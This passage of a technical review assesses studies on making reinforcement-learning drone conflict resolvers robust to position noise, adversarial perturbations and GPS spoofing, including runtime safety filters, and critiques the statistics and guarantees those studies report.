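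Some biases can be detected from the data. If drones have to follow fixed routes, a position 30 metres to the side of a route is probably wrong, and a network could learn to correct it. An error along the route looks normal, but it is the one that changes the expected arrival time at a crossing, by 1.5 seconds for a 30-metre error at 20 m/s. The sideways correction could also fail in service if the simulator always keeps drones exactly on their routes but wind pushes real ones off them.

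*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (Joshi, Kapur and Kandath, 2023) studied a policy trained with PPO to steer a simulated drone around obstacles. The measurement noise had an unknown nonzero mean, or bias. Low-pass and Kalman filters improved performance when the noise was unbiased.

Adding artificial noise during evaluation also improved performance in some scenarios. This may be because a bias can keep an observation on the wrong side of a boundary between actions, and added noise occasionally moves it to the correct side. Adding noise is not a dependable remedy for aircraft, because it can also move a correct observation to the wrong side.

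### A small gain for one drone policy, a threefold gain for another

The two most direct studies of random-noise training for drone resolvers got different results. Vlaskin and colleagues trained two policies that give speed and heading commands, one on exact positions and one with Gaussian noise in the observed positions. They call the difference in losses of separation "minor" in the abstract but give no figure there. Both policies tended to change speed and stay on course, and the learned model consistently had fewer losses of separation than MVP.

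In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger gain for drones and air taxis. They trained several versions of a ground-based resolver with position noise, communication loss and sensor defects. The best version, trained on several kinds of disturbance, had a third as many critical safety violations as a baseline trained in ideal conditions. Its evaluation included non-cooperative aircraft, which do not take part in resolving the conflict.

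The results probably differ mainly because the types of error differ. Position noise makes the traffic picture slightly wrong, but it still resembles many in a clean-trained policy's training data. A lost link or a defective sensor can remove an aircraft from the picture or leave it frozen, and neither occurs in that data. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in other fields. Models that performed well without disturbances also tended to perform well under mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

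The noise may also have been so mild that the policy Vlaskin and colleagues trained on clean data still kept nearly all drones apart, which would leave few losses of separation for noise training to prevent. A small improvement would also take many episodes to detect. For example, detecting a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 losses per episode takes about 3,500 episodes with each policy.

Training on exact data still involves some disturbance, because reinforcement learning programs deliberately try random actions. The policy therefore learns from situations in which it or a neighbouring aircraft has just made a mistake, which may teach it to leave some margin. Li and colleagues found that more of this random exploration made the PPO-based methods more robust.

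Architecture is a weaker explanation. Fremond, Xu and Inalhan had earlier developed a ground-based resolver with a shared policy trained by PPO, in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*. In 2026, Fremond and colleagues used a transformer and applied one shared policy to all the aircraft under its control, but their baseline was a version of the same resolver, so a better network alone would have improved both. The transformer could still have helped if it learned more from the degraded data than a simpler network would.

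The behaviour of other traffic may also explain part of the gap. When two cooperating drones are in conflict, one can make up for the other's mistake. If the intruder does not react, only the resolver can manoeuvre, so its errors are more likely to end in a violation. Brittain and colleagues varied this factor separately for air taxis by leaving a share of the fleet without separation logic, so that those aircraft kept their original speeds and altitudes. If "ideal conditions" for the Fremond baseline also meant cooperative traffic, part of its disadvantage may have come from unfamiliar traffic behaviour rather than bad data.

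The number of violations a threefold reduction prevents also depends on the starting rate. Going from 0.9 violations per episode to 0.3 prevents thirty times as many as going from 0.03 to 0.01. The threefold figure is for the best of several versions, and the best result is partly luck. If five equally good versions each had 10 expected violations, the lowest count would average about 6. It would rarely be as low as 3, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole reduction unless the counts were very small.

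The two studies also used different measures, one counting losses of separation and the other critical violations. Noise training could prevent many of the closest approaches but have little effect on how often drones pass just inside the minimum separation. Critical violations would then fall sharply, with little change in the total number of losses of separation. Reporting the closest distance in each encounter would show whether this happened.

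Comparing the learned policies with MVP has a similar problem. MVP aims for exactly the required separation, so a policy that leaves a wider margin will usually lose separation less often on noisy data. Increasing MVP's separation distance until both resolvers cause the same delay would show whether the learned policy handles noise better or is only more cautious. The preference for speed changes is also worth testing separately in head-on encounters, because two drones flying directly towards each other cannot avoid a collision by changing speed unless one of them stops or turns back.

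One experiment could test most of these explanations. An engineer would train the same network several times in each of four ways: on exact data with cooperative traffic, on degraded data with cooperative traffic, on exact data with some non-reacting traffic, and on degraded data with some non-reacting traffic. The engineer would then test every trained network on the same scenarios with position noise alone, missing reports alone, and the two combined.

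The best version in the 2026 study remained robust when cooperative aircraft mixed with non-cooperative ones whose intentions stayed fixed, but it did somewhat worse when all the other traffic was non-cooperative and could change its intentions. Training on degraded data also does not create more warning time. From simulations with conventional manned aircraft, Fremond and colleagues concluded that adding drones to existing airspace remains hazardous for a ground-based resolver with a short look-ahead and too little time to react.

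### Robustness to one error and failure under another

The study by Li and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a policy trained on position noise will also cope with late actions or a faulty transponder, though none of the study's tasks involves keeping aircraft separated. They evaluated each of 3,060 training runs in 27 settings, for a total of 82,620 experiments. One setting had no disturbance. In 13 others they measured performance during a disturbance, and in the remaining 13 they measured recovery after it. The disturbances affected observations, actions or the environment, and most came in two forms, a small error for every agent and a larger one for a single agent.

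The study tested, for every pair of disturbances, whether the models that did well under one also did well under the other. The relationship was much weaker between different kinds of disturbance, such as observation errors and action errors, than within one kind. It was also weaker between errors that affect one agent and errors that affect all of them. A conflict resolver that tolerates a few metres of ordinary satellite positioning error on every drone may therefore still fail when one drone reports a position hundreds of metres wrong.

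The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the main robustness test imply 156 data points, so the analysis seems to have counted each pair twice. Correcting for this would lower the F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. For the difference between kinds of disturbance, F would fall from 9.5 to about 4.7, which is still significant at the 5 per cent level. For the difference between one agent and all agents, it would fall from 4.4 to about 2, which is probably not significant.

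All the models in these comparisons were trained without disturbances, so the correlations are not direct evidence of what noise training would do. Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods that provide more direct evidence. Policies trained to withstand wrong actions remained vulnerable to wrong observations, and agents trained against small errors across the whole group failed when a single agent had a large one.

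A resolver's training errors should cover each type in the specification, including rare faults in one aircraft as well as small errors in all of them, because training on one type, such as position noise, cannot replace training on another, such as missing reports or a slow autopilot. The learning program's settings also need equally careful tuning for every version of the policy. Li and colleagues improved robustness by an average of 35 per cent by choosing better settings, without adding any disturbances to the training. If an engineer tunes the noise-trained policy carefully and leaves the clean-trained one at its defaults, the engineer may credit the noise with an improvement that came from the tuning.

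## Training against worst-case and spoofed reports

Random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. A drone that observes itself and five neighbours, each with two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, receives 24 numbers. If each could be too high or too low by a fixed amount, there would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations of errors. A simulator that draws errors at random may never produce the few combinations that turn a safe decision into a dangerous one, but a spoofer may look for them. Worst-case training replaces the random draw with an adversary that searches for the most damaging errors, and trains the policy on the results.

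### A false picture of an unchanged world

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the theory behind this approach, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of all the false observations that an adversary may substitute for the true state s. For a drone, B(s) might contain every position within 60 metres of the true one. The policy acts on the observation the adversary picks, but the aircraft still move from their true positions.

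The adversary's choice also depends on the policy under attack, because an error that misleads one network may not affect another. In a partially observable process, the observation probabilities are the same for every policy. The theory also differs from older work on robust decision processes, in which the adversary changes how the world behaves, for example by changing a robot's mass, and the policy still observes the true state.

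If the policy is fixed, the worst adversary is fairly easy to define. In each state s it chooses the false observation ŝ that gives

min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

Here π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a after observing ŝ, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking that action in the true state s while the attack continues. The false observation affects the result only through the action the policy takes. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation over all states converges to the lowest total reward that any such adversary can cause.

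Finding the best policy against the worst adversary is much harder. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that never acts at random, but under attack, random actions can be better. Suppose a drone should speed up if it will reach a crossing first and slow down if it will be second, and the adversary can always make one case look like the other. A policy with a fixed response to each observation is then wrong every time, while one that chooses at random is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues also show that in some problems no policy is best in every state, so training has to trade worse results in some states for better results in others.

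Their practical method is to penalise the policy during training if its action probabilities change a lot when the observation changes within B(s). A theorem supports this. The largest loss of value under attack is at most α times the largest change in action probabilities, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest one-step reward)

and γ is the discount factor. The theorem measures the change by total variation distance, which is 0.1 if a tenth of the probability moves from one action to another. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward. But two discounted totals can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the theorem is informative only if no false observation, in any state, shifts more than about 1 per cent of the probability. It gives a reason to train for stable actions, but it is too loose to support a safety case.

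In tests on ten tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, the penalty made PPO and two other learning algorithms considerably more robust. In several tasks it also improved performance when there was no attack. Training on attacked observations without such a penalty often made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. In one earlier attempt by other researchers, such training raised the score under attack in the game Pong from −21 to only −5, on a scale from −21 to +21.

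In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and Chen (2021) trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, which produced much stronger attacks than earlier methods. They then alternated between training the policy and training the adversary, and found that policies with a memory of past observations and actions could be more robust.

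### The worst report from one gradient

The March 2026 study by Zongo and colleagues applies state-adversarial training to many drones at once. It uses the corruption probability R and the error limits described earlier (60 metres on each axis, 2 m/s and 5 degrees) for every aircraft in the observation, including the ownship.

The study defines the worst false observation as the one to which the critic gives the lowest value. Searching for it exactly would take too long, so the method assumes that the critic's estimate V changes along a straight slope near the true state S:

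V(Ξ) ≈ V(S) + Σ (slope for each number) × (shift in that number),

where Ξ is the false observation. Each term in the sum depends on one shift only. The total is therefore lowest when every number moves by its full allowance in the direction that lowers V, which is the sign formula given earlier. The table works through this for one intruder, using invented slopes.

| Number | Slope of V | Chosen shift | Predicted change in V |
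|---|---|---|---|
| East position | +0.002 per metre | −60 m | −0.12 |
| North position | −0.001 per metre | +60 m | −0.06 |
| Speed | −0.03 per m/s | +2 m/s | −0.06 |
| Heading | +0.01 per degree | −5° | −0.05 |

The predicted fall in value is 0.29. One gradient calculation gives the slopes for every aircraft in the observation. Iterative attacks repeat this calculation, often ten or more times per observation, which adds substantial computation over millions of training steps.

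Zongo and colleagues prove that the straight-line estimate of the lowest value has an error of at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where ‖κ‖ is the overall size of the allowed shifts and L limits how quickly the slopes change. Halving the allowed shifts therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. They add that the slopes of a network like theirs can change abruptly, in which case no such L exists. A weaker bound then applies, proportional to ‖κ‖ and to the largest change in the slopes.

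A 60-metre shift is large in this setting, however. Suppose an intruder will pass 20 metres to the right of the ownship, and the critic's value falls as the miss distance shrinks. The formula moves the intruder 60 metres to the left, so it passes 40 metres away on the other side, farther than before. An exact search would move it only 20 metres, reducing the miss distance to zero. The reward also drops by one point when two drones come within 100 metres of each other, so the slope at 150 metres may be a poor guide to the value at 90. These errors are therefore designed to be harmful but are not necessarily the worst possible.

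The algorithm also calculates the false observation separately for each drone, so two drones can receive different false positions for the same neighbour in the same second. A spoofed satellite signal would not cause this discrepancy.

### Two training phases and two penalties

Training has two phases. In the first, PPO trains a teacher, made up of an actor and a critic, on exact observations. In the second, the teacher is frozen and a new network trains on false observations calculated from the teacher's critic. Because the teacher never changes, the adversary keeps attacking the same weak points even as the new policy learns. R takes six values from 0 to 0.5 during this second phase.

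The training objective adds two penalties to the usual PPO terms. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)].

The divergence is zero if the policy gives the same action probabilities on the true and false observations. If it gives "slow down", "hold" and "speed up" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the true observation, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the false one, the divergence is 0.18.

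The invariance penalty is the divergence between the new policy's action probabilities on the true observation and on the false one. It discourages the policy from choosing different actions because of the attack. Zhang and colleagues penalise changes across the whole set of allowed observations, whereas this penalty covers only the one that the formula selects.

The anchoring penalty is the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the new policy's when both are given the true observation. It keeps the new policy close to behavior that already worked on clean data. Each penalty has a weight of 0.01.

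Anchoring is needed because the easiest way for a policy to respond identically to true and false observations is to ignore the traffic. For example, a policy that always holds its speed has an invariance penalty of zero but resolves no conflicts.

### Near-zero NMACs up to a corruption probability of 0.35

Zongo and colleagues tested the robust policy on the same routes and at the same levels of corruption as the policy trained on clean data. The abstract reports the results as "collision rates", but the simulations counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

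| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact observations only | Near-zero NMACs up to R of about 0.25; about 18 per episode at 0.95 |
| False observations, both penalties | Near-zero NMACs up to R of about 0.35; about 5 per episode at 0.95 |
| False observations, invariance penalty only | Many NMACs even at R = 0 |
| False observations, anchoring penalty only | Good at low R; sharp deterioration above about 0.5 |

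With exact observations, the robust policy kept drones apart about as well as the policy trained on clean data. It kept larger minimum distances at every level of corruption, and this advantage grew as R increased.

The gain from 0.25 to 0.35 is larger than it looks, because the chance of five false observations in a row, about enough to slow a drone from cruise to its minimum speed, is five times higher at 0.35 (0.5 per cent against 0.1). The policy had trained on R up to 0.5, so its NMACs began to rise at levels it had already encountered, and more exposure to the same errors might not have helped much.

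At 0.95, the robust policy had about 70 per cent fewer NMACs than the clean-trained one. Its five per episode is also below the earlier rough estimate of 8 to 15 close passes at the crossing if all drones ignored each other, but it is still far too many for any real operation.

The ablation, which removes one penalty at a time, confirms that the invariance penalty fails without an anchor. It also suggests that the invariance penalty matters most when false observations outnumber true ones, since the version without it did well at low R. No version omitted both penalties, and none was trained on random errors of the same size. The paper acknowledges that its experiments show only that training on adversarial errors helps. The experiments do not show that this method is better than iterative adversarial training or than ordinary noise, which would be simpler and take less computation.

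The comparison may also favour the robust policy. The paper doesn't specify which critic generated the false observations in the final test. If it was the teacher's, as in training, the attack targeted the clean-trained policy's own weak points. The robust policy faced errors calculated for a different network, and it had already trained on errors of that kind. A fair test would attack each policy through its own critic and then with an independent method.

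Zongo and colleagues report NMACs and minimum distances but not flight times or counts of speed changes, so it isn't clear how much of the extra separation came from flying more slowly.

### A guarantee that allows the worst outcome

The study also offers a mathematical guarantee. If B is the average KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations, the expected loss of value is at most

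γR/(1 − γ) × Q_max × √(2B),

where Q_max is the largest size that an action's value can have. Zongo and colleagues conclude that safety performance degrades at most linearly with R.

With the study's discount factor of 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.01 (a shift in probability from 50 to 57 per cent between two actions), the bound is 4.9 × Q_max. Values lie between −Q_max and +Q_max, so the loss can never exceed 2 × Q_max. Because rewards in this study are never positive, the actual limit is Q_max. The bound is therefore almost five times the largest possible loss.

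At the same B, the bound is informative only when R is below 0.07. To limit the loss to 1 per cent of Q_max at R = 0.35, B would have to be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which means almost no reaction to the false data. The paper gives no measured value of B for the trained policy.

Another problem is that the bound, as stated, fails for a policy that always holds its speed. The bound compares the ordinary value with a "robust value" in which the value of the false state, V(Ξ), has weight R. For this policy B is zero, so the bound implies that the robust value is no lower than the ordinary one. But whenever the false observation looks more dangerous, V(Ξ) is lower than the value of the true state, so the robust value must be lower too.

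The proof instead adds up the harm from choosing actions based on false observations. The argument works for that quantity if B is an average over the situations that occur under attack, and if the neighbouring drones still receive true observations. In a real satellite outage or spoofing attack, the neighbours may be misled at the same time.

B also measures the response only to the false observation that the formula selects, so the guarantee does not cover a spoofer who chooses a different one within the same limits.

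### False alarms and hidden intruders

The adversary of Zhang and colleagues searches for the observation that causes the most harmful action, while the one in the drone study searches for the observation that would have the lowest value if the false state were real. These two criteria can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose an intruder is on a collision course. The expected total reward is −1 if the ownship slows down and −20 if it holds its speed. The adversary can leave the observation unchanged, exaggerate the danger or hide it.

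| Observation | Critic's value | Policy's action | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: collision course | −1 | Slow down | −1 |
| Intruder closer and faster than it is | −6 | Slow down | −1 |
| Intruder passing at a safe distance | 0 | Hold speed | −20 |

An adversary that minimises the critic's value chooses the second row, which does no harm because the ownship slows down anyway. Zhang's adversary chooses the third row, as would a spoofer who wants to cause a collision.

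False alarms can still be dangerous, since a drone that slows for no reason lets the one behind it catch up, though this takes time. Drones flying 30 seconds apart at 20 m/s have a gap of 600 metres. If the leader slows to its minimum of 7.5 m/s and the follower does not react, the gap shrinks to 100 metres after about 40 seconds.

Training mainly on reports that exaggerate danger could make a policy less cautious. If many of the intruders that appear close are actually farther away, the policy with the highest average reward reacts less strongly to one that appears close. But protecting against a hidden intruder requires more caution when the traffic looks safe. The published tests do not show whether training made the policy less cautious, because the robust policy faced only the adversary that minimises the critic's value.

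An engineer could check the finished policy with a different attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that the critic from training can guide an attack poorly, and they designed two attacks that don't use it. The maximal action difference attack, one of the two, needs only the policy and searches for the allowed observation that changes the action probabilities most. It could find observations that hide an intruder as well as ones that cause a false alarm.

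During training, the adversary should choose errors by their effect on what actually happens. PPO's critic scores only states, so one option is to train a separate network to score actions. Another is to train a second policy that outputs the errors and receives the negative of the resolver's true reward, as Zhang and Chen did. This takes more computation than a single gradient, but it includes errors that hide real traffic.

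### An attack that lasts longer than a second

Zongo and colleagues list three main limits on their results. The study includes no rival robust method, the simulator decides independently each second whether an observation is false, and it does not model delay, packet loss or reports from different moments.

Independent errors are easier for the policy to handle than a real spoofing attack. At R = 0.35, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average before the policy receives an exact one. In the drag-off attack described in the paper, the spoofer matches the genuine satellite signal, takes over the receiver's tracking of it, and then moves the calculated position away slowly enough to look like normal flight. Every report is false from then on, and all the errors point the same way. The paper predicts that its policy's advantage over the clean-trained one will shrink as attacks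 become more persistent.

For the same reason, R is not the success rate of an attack. If 35 per cent of spoofing attempts succeed, about a third of the targeted drones have false positions for as long as the attack lasts, and the rest have none. Tolerating R = 0.35 therefore does not show that a policy can handle most of the range of success rates in the field experiments the paper cites, which was 5 to 40 per cent.

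State-adversarial training can represent a slow attack if the simulator adds the current position offset to the state and lets the adversary control only how the offset changes. If the offset can change by up to 2 m/s along one axis, the adversary needs at least 30 seconds to move a drone's reported position by 60 metres. It must therefore keep pushing the offset in one direction, so the policy trains on whole encounters with a consistent error. The policy should not receive the offset as an input, since a real drone would not have access to it.

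*Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks* (Panda and Guo, 2023) is the nearest earlier work on missing messages. It combined gradient-based attacks with packet loss in a study of learned conflict resolution for drones. Testing them together matters because the two kinds of error can reinforce each other. If the last report before a gap is false, the policy may act on it until the next one arrives, whereas without the gap a true report could correct the mistake a second later.

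### Training against wrong actions

An adversary can also interfere with the policy's actions instead of its observations. *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024) uses this approach to defend against spoofing attacks meant to create conflicts between drones. The idea is that a false position does harm by causing a wrong action, so a policy that can recover from wrong actions may also tolerate false positions.

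In action-robust training, two policies learn together. One flies the drone, the other tries to make it fail, and they share a critic. The simulator carries out a mixture of their actions,

a = (1 − α) × (agent's action) + α × (adversary's action).

With α = 0.1, if the agent orders a heading of 90 degrees and the adversary orders 180 degrees, the drone flies at 99 degrees. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward. The agent therefore learns to leave enough room to absorb small, hostile changes to its course. Random noise in the training updates helps keep the pair from settling on a poor solution.

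A larger α can make performance worse. In a later study using the same kind of training, the average reward fell and varied more as α rose from 0.1 to 0.4, and α = 0.1 gave the most stable value estimates under attack.

This training only loosely imitates a spoofed position. Both policies observe the true state, so the agent's own choice, which makes up 90 per cent of the action at α = 0.1, is based on correct data. Under spoofing, the agent's whole action may be wrong, possibly in the same direction at every step.

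### A curriculum of stronger errors

That later study, *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), starts from an action-robust policy and adds false observations. It is the first version, under a different title, of the single-drone study mentioned earlier for its spoofing test.

The drone flies about 13 distance units to a fixed goal, with a protective radius of 1.5 units. In the tests, up to eight obstacles move along set paths and do not react. The policy observes the direction and distance to the goal and the nearest obstacle, along with the obstacle's velocity. It chooses a heading and how strongly the goal attracts the drone and the obstacle repels it. The length of a unit is not stated, so the results cannot be converted into a separation distance in metres.

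The adversary uses ten gradient steps per observation to find errors that increase the policy's training loss. Training begins with small errors and raises their limit, ε, in steps of 0.25. At each stage, the program compares the critic's prediction errors, which have the same form as the one-step advantage in PPO, with those from the previous, easier stage. It sorts both batches of 128 prediction errors by size, averages the differences between matching entries to get the Wasserstein-1 distance, and adjusts the critic to reduce that distance. This is meant to keep the critic from losing what it learned under weaker attacks as the attacks get stronger, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

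During this adaptation, the revised method trains the critic with only this loss. Matching the sorted lists does not ensure that the critic is right about any particular situation. A critic with large errors in safe traffic and small ones in dangerous traffic can produce the same list as a critic with the opposite pattern, but only the first would be much use to a resolver.

The first version gives average rewards under two attacks that the curriculum policy had not trained on. One was a stronger gradient attack with 50 steps, and the other added a constant bias of 0.05 units to the drone's position. Rewards closer to zero are better.

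| Policy | Gradient attack, ε = 4 | Spoofing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | −49.4 | −60.1 |
| Ordinary, no robust training | −52.9 | −71.2 |
| State-adversarial | −55.7 | −363.1 |
| Adversarial meta-learning | −59.0 | −327.8 |
| Adversary sometimes takes over the action | −74.3 | −248.0 |
| Adversary changes part of every action | −89.0 | −307.1 |

The curriculum policy did best, but under the gradient attack its advantage over the ordinary policy is small compared with the standard deviation of each policy's rewards, which is 11 to 12. Under spoofing, the gain is about 16 per cent. The abstract also reports over 30 per cent fewer "conflict events", which appear to be entries into the buffer zone around an obstacle.

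Every other robust method did far worse under spoofing than no robust training at all, but this does not show that the method of Zhang and colleagues fails against spoofing. The revised paper gives the training length of its state-adversarial policy as 40 episodes in one place and 100 in another. At up to 500 steps per episode, that is at most 50,000 steps, compared with 2 million in the drone study by Zongo and colleagues. The policy also had to tolerate errors of up to 4.0 in every number it observed. If those errors are in the same units as the protective radius of 1.5, the policy was being trained to respond in the same way to an obstacle directly ahead and one well clear of its path.

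In the revised version, the curriculum policy completed about 99 to 100 per cent of its missions under the fixed bias. A mission counts as complete if the drone reaches its goal within 500 steps, so the completion rate does not measure separation. A drone could pass inside an obstacle's buffer and still complete its mission, or fail because it took a long detour to stay safe.

The size of the bias is also uncertain. If every position was off by the same 0.05 units, the error was only a thirtieth of the protective radius. For drones with a 100-metre minimum separation, that would be about 3 metres, well within ordinary satellite positioning error. But the first version mentions an "induced drift", and the large drops in reward suggest the effect may have built up over time.

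### A spoof that makes obstacles look farther away

The revised study adds an attack much closer to the hidden-intruder case. When the drone comes near an obstacle, the spoofer shifts the drone's apparent position away from the obstacle, so the drone seems to have more room than it does. Limits on the shift's size, speed and acceleration prevent obvious jumps.

Most of the policies still reached the goal under this attack. The curriculum policy needed the fewest steps and earned the highest reward at every traffic density, over 100 episodes each. It also had the smallest gap between its observed and actual closest distances. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a more accurate internal representation of risk.

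A simpler explanation is that the policy gives the spoofer less opportunity to build up an error. The spoofer controls the size of the position error but acts only near obstacles, so staying farther from them or passing them more quickly would shrink the gap even if the policy treated every false position as true. That could still be a useful form of robustness, but the true closest distance would measure it better.

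The best evidence on separation comes from comparing stopping points for the curriculum. In 100 episodes with eight obstacles and the fixed bias, the action-robust policy averaged the most conflicts before any curriculum training. Stopping the curriculum at ε = 3, 4 or 5 gave similar, lower averages, with the least variation at ε = 4. In this test, training against wrong actions alone was therefore not enough, and training on false observations reduced conflicts even though it did not include the spoofing attack.

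These results may be slightly optimistic. The comparison that supports stopping at ε = 4 used the same bias as the spoofing test, so the test was not completely independent if that comparison guided the choice. The paper also leaves evaluation on independently trained networks to future work, and a second training run could reorder policies with similar scores.

The revised paper also presents a theorem meant to guarantee that robustness carries over to unseen attacks. According to the theorem, if two attacks produce similar distributions of prediction errors, the underlying traffic behaviour must also be similar. The proof relies on an inequality for smooth functions but applies it backwards. Similar traffic does produce similar prediction errors, but very different traffic can produce them too. If the prediction error were always zero, for example, it could not be used to infer where the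 obstacles are. The transfer to spoofing has therefore been shown only experimentally, for one simulated drone and two attacks, and a designer would have to test any other attack separately.

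## Correcting the observation or overriding the action in flight

Training cannot cover every kind of bad data, and an operator may not be able to retrain a network that another company supplied. The operator can instead leave the network unchanged and add a safeguard that runs in flight. The safeguard can correct the observation before the network receives it or replace the action the network chooses.

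In their July 2026 study, Zongo and Wei compared these two safeguards on the clean-trained drone policy described earlier. The drones can change only their speed, and the NMAC distance is 100 metres. Both safeguards first compute the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the reports.

### The worst traffic that fits the reports

In this study, every observation is a mixture of the true state s and a false state ξ:

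o = (1 − R)s + Rξ.

R is the degradation intensity. With the limits given earlier, 60 metres on each horizontal axis and 2 m/s in speed, an observation at R = 0.5 is wrong by at most 30 metres on each axis and 1 m/s. The true state must therefore lie within those distances of the observation, and the uncertainty set contains all the possible true states within that range.

Nobody knows R in flight, so the designer has to assume a value, R_max. At R_max = 0.7, each drone could be up to 42 metres from its reported position on each axis, and its speed could be wrong by 1.4 m/s.

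To find the most dangerous state in the set, the safeguards use a barrier function, a number that measures the safety margin:

h = |r|² − D² + α(r · v).

Here r and v are the relative position and velocity of two drones, D is 100 metres, and α, in seconds, sets how much the closing speed counts. The last term is negative when the drones are closing, and the first two terms cancel at exactly 100 metres, so any pair closing at that distance has a negative h. Keeping h at or above zero therefore keeps the drones apart.

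The worst-case state is the one with the lowest h. Zongo and Wei calculate it by moving both drones 42 metres towards each other on each axis, which shrinks the gap by 84 metres per axis, or up to 119 metres diagonally. They also adjust each speed by 1.4 m/s so that the drones approach each other faster.

Observation filtering gives this worst-case state to the policy in place of the report and carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Action filtering gives the policy the original report, then checks its action against the worst-case state. An action passes if

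h(next second) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now).

With the study's γ of 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per second. If the policy's action would break this limit, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets it. If none of the three actions meets it, the filter chooses the one with the highest predicted h. A barrier function that limits actions in this way is called a control barrier function.

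### One crossing under both safeguards

Suppose drone A is flying east, 280 metres from a crossing, and drone B is flying north, 300 metres from it. Both fly at 20 m/s, so A will arrive one second before B. The degradation intensity is 0.5, and the errors make the drones look farther apart and slower than they are.

| Traffic picture | Distance apart | Speed of each drone | Time to closest approach | Miss distance |
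|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 410 m | 20 m/s | 14.5 s | 14 m |
| Reported | 495 m | 19 m/s | 18.4 s | 14 m |
| Corrected, R_max = 0.7 | 376 m | 20.4 m/s | 13.0 s | 14 m |

The errors here lie along the line of relative motion, so they make the conflict look less urgent but do not hide it. With observation filtering, the policy on each drone receives the values in the bottom row. If the policy has learned to send the first drone ahead and hold the second back, A can speed up and B can slow down sooner than they would have with the reported data.

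With action filtering and α = 5 seconds, h is about 77,400 in the corrected picture. The filter allows an action by A only if the predicted value of h is at least 62,000.

| Action by A | Predicted h | Share of margin kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 64,800 | 84% | Passes |
| Hold speed | 60,700 | 78% | Fails |
| Speed up | 56,800 | 73% | Fails |

The filter makes A slow down. B's filter runs the same calculation and also allows only slowing down. Each filter assumes that the other drone will hold its speed, but both brake by the same amount. A therefore stays 20 metres nearer the crossing than B, and as long as their speeds match, they will still pass 14 metres apart. The filter has also ruled out the better solution, in which A speeds up and B slows down.

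If neither drone brakes during the next two seconds, no action will pass for either of them, even though they will still be 354 metres apart.

### What happened in the simulations

Zongo and Wei tested 21 degradation intensities from 0 to 1, with 100 episodes for each setting. The table shows NMACs per episode without filtering, as given earlier, and with observation filtering at R_max = 0.7 and α = 5 seconds.

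| Actual R | Unfiltered | Observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Over 100 episodes, the rates at R = 0.25 correspond to 19 NMACs without the filter and 2 with it. If NMACs are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 comparisons. This is good evidence that the filter reduces NMACs on degraded data in this simulator.

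The filter's harm on exact data is much less certain. NMACs rose from two to eight, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time even if the filter made no difference. Detecting a difference between true rates of 0.02 and 0.08 would take roughly 220 episodes with each version. An increase is still plausible, because the filter moves the drones' correctly reported positions towards each other, which causes needless braking.

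The paper reports averages of 0.24 without the filter and 0.02 with it, a reduction it gives as 90 per cent. The six rows above average 0.27 and 0.035, a reduction of 87 per cent. The published averages may cover all 21 intensities, though the paper doesn't specify this. The filtered averages would then be consistent if the rate was near 0.01 at most of the other intensities.

Some percentages don't fit the counts either. The paper gives a 97 per cent reduction at R = 0.35, which would leave about half an NMAC out of 19, whereas a fall from 19 to 1 is 95 per cent. The percentage may be an average over more runs than the 100 mentioned. None of this changes the main result, but a reader can't reproduce the headline figure from the table.

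Action filtering gave no clear improvement at any of the five assumed intensities. At R_max = 1.0, it replaced nearly every action when the actual degradation was low, but the NMAC rate was statistically indistinguishable from the unfiltered policy's. A breakdown of which actions the filter replaced, and with what, would help explain this surprising result.

Observation filtering also raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. That 125-metre increase is close to the largest correction of 119 metres, so the filter may work mainly by adding a margin. Zongo and Wei did not compare it with a simpler safeguard that subtracts a fixed distance from every gap.

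### When the correction goes too far

The position formula always moves the drones by the full allowance, even when they are closer together than that. It then overshoots the smallest possible distance in the uncertainty set, which is zero. Suppose one drone is following another along an east–west route, with a reported gap of 50 metres. Subtracting the 84-metre allowance gives −34 metres, so the drone behind appears to be 34 metres in front. A policy that receives these positions might speed up the follower when it should slow it down.

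This happens on any axis where the gap is below 84 metres, even if the drones are far apart on the other axis. If two drones on the same route report positions 1 metre apart sideways, the correction puts them 83 metres apart sideways, in the opposite direction.

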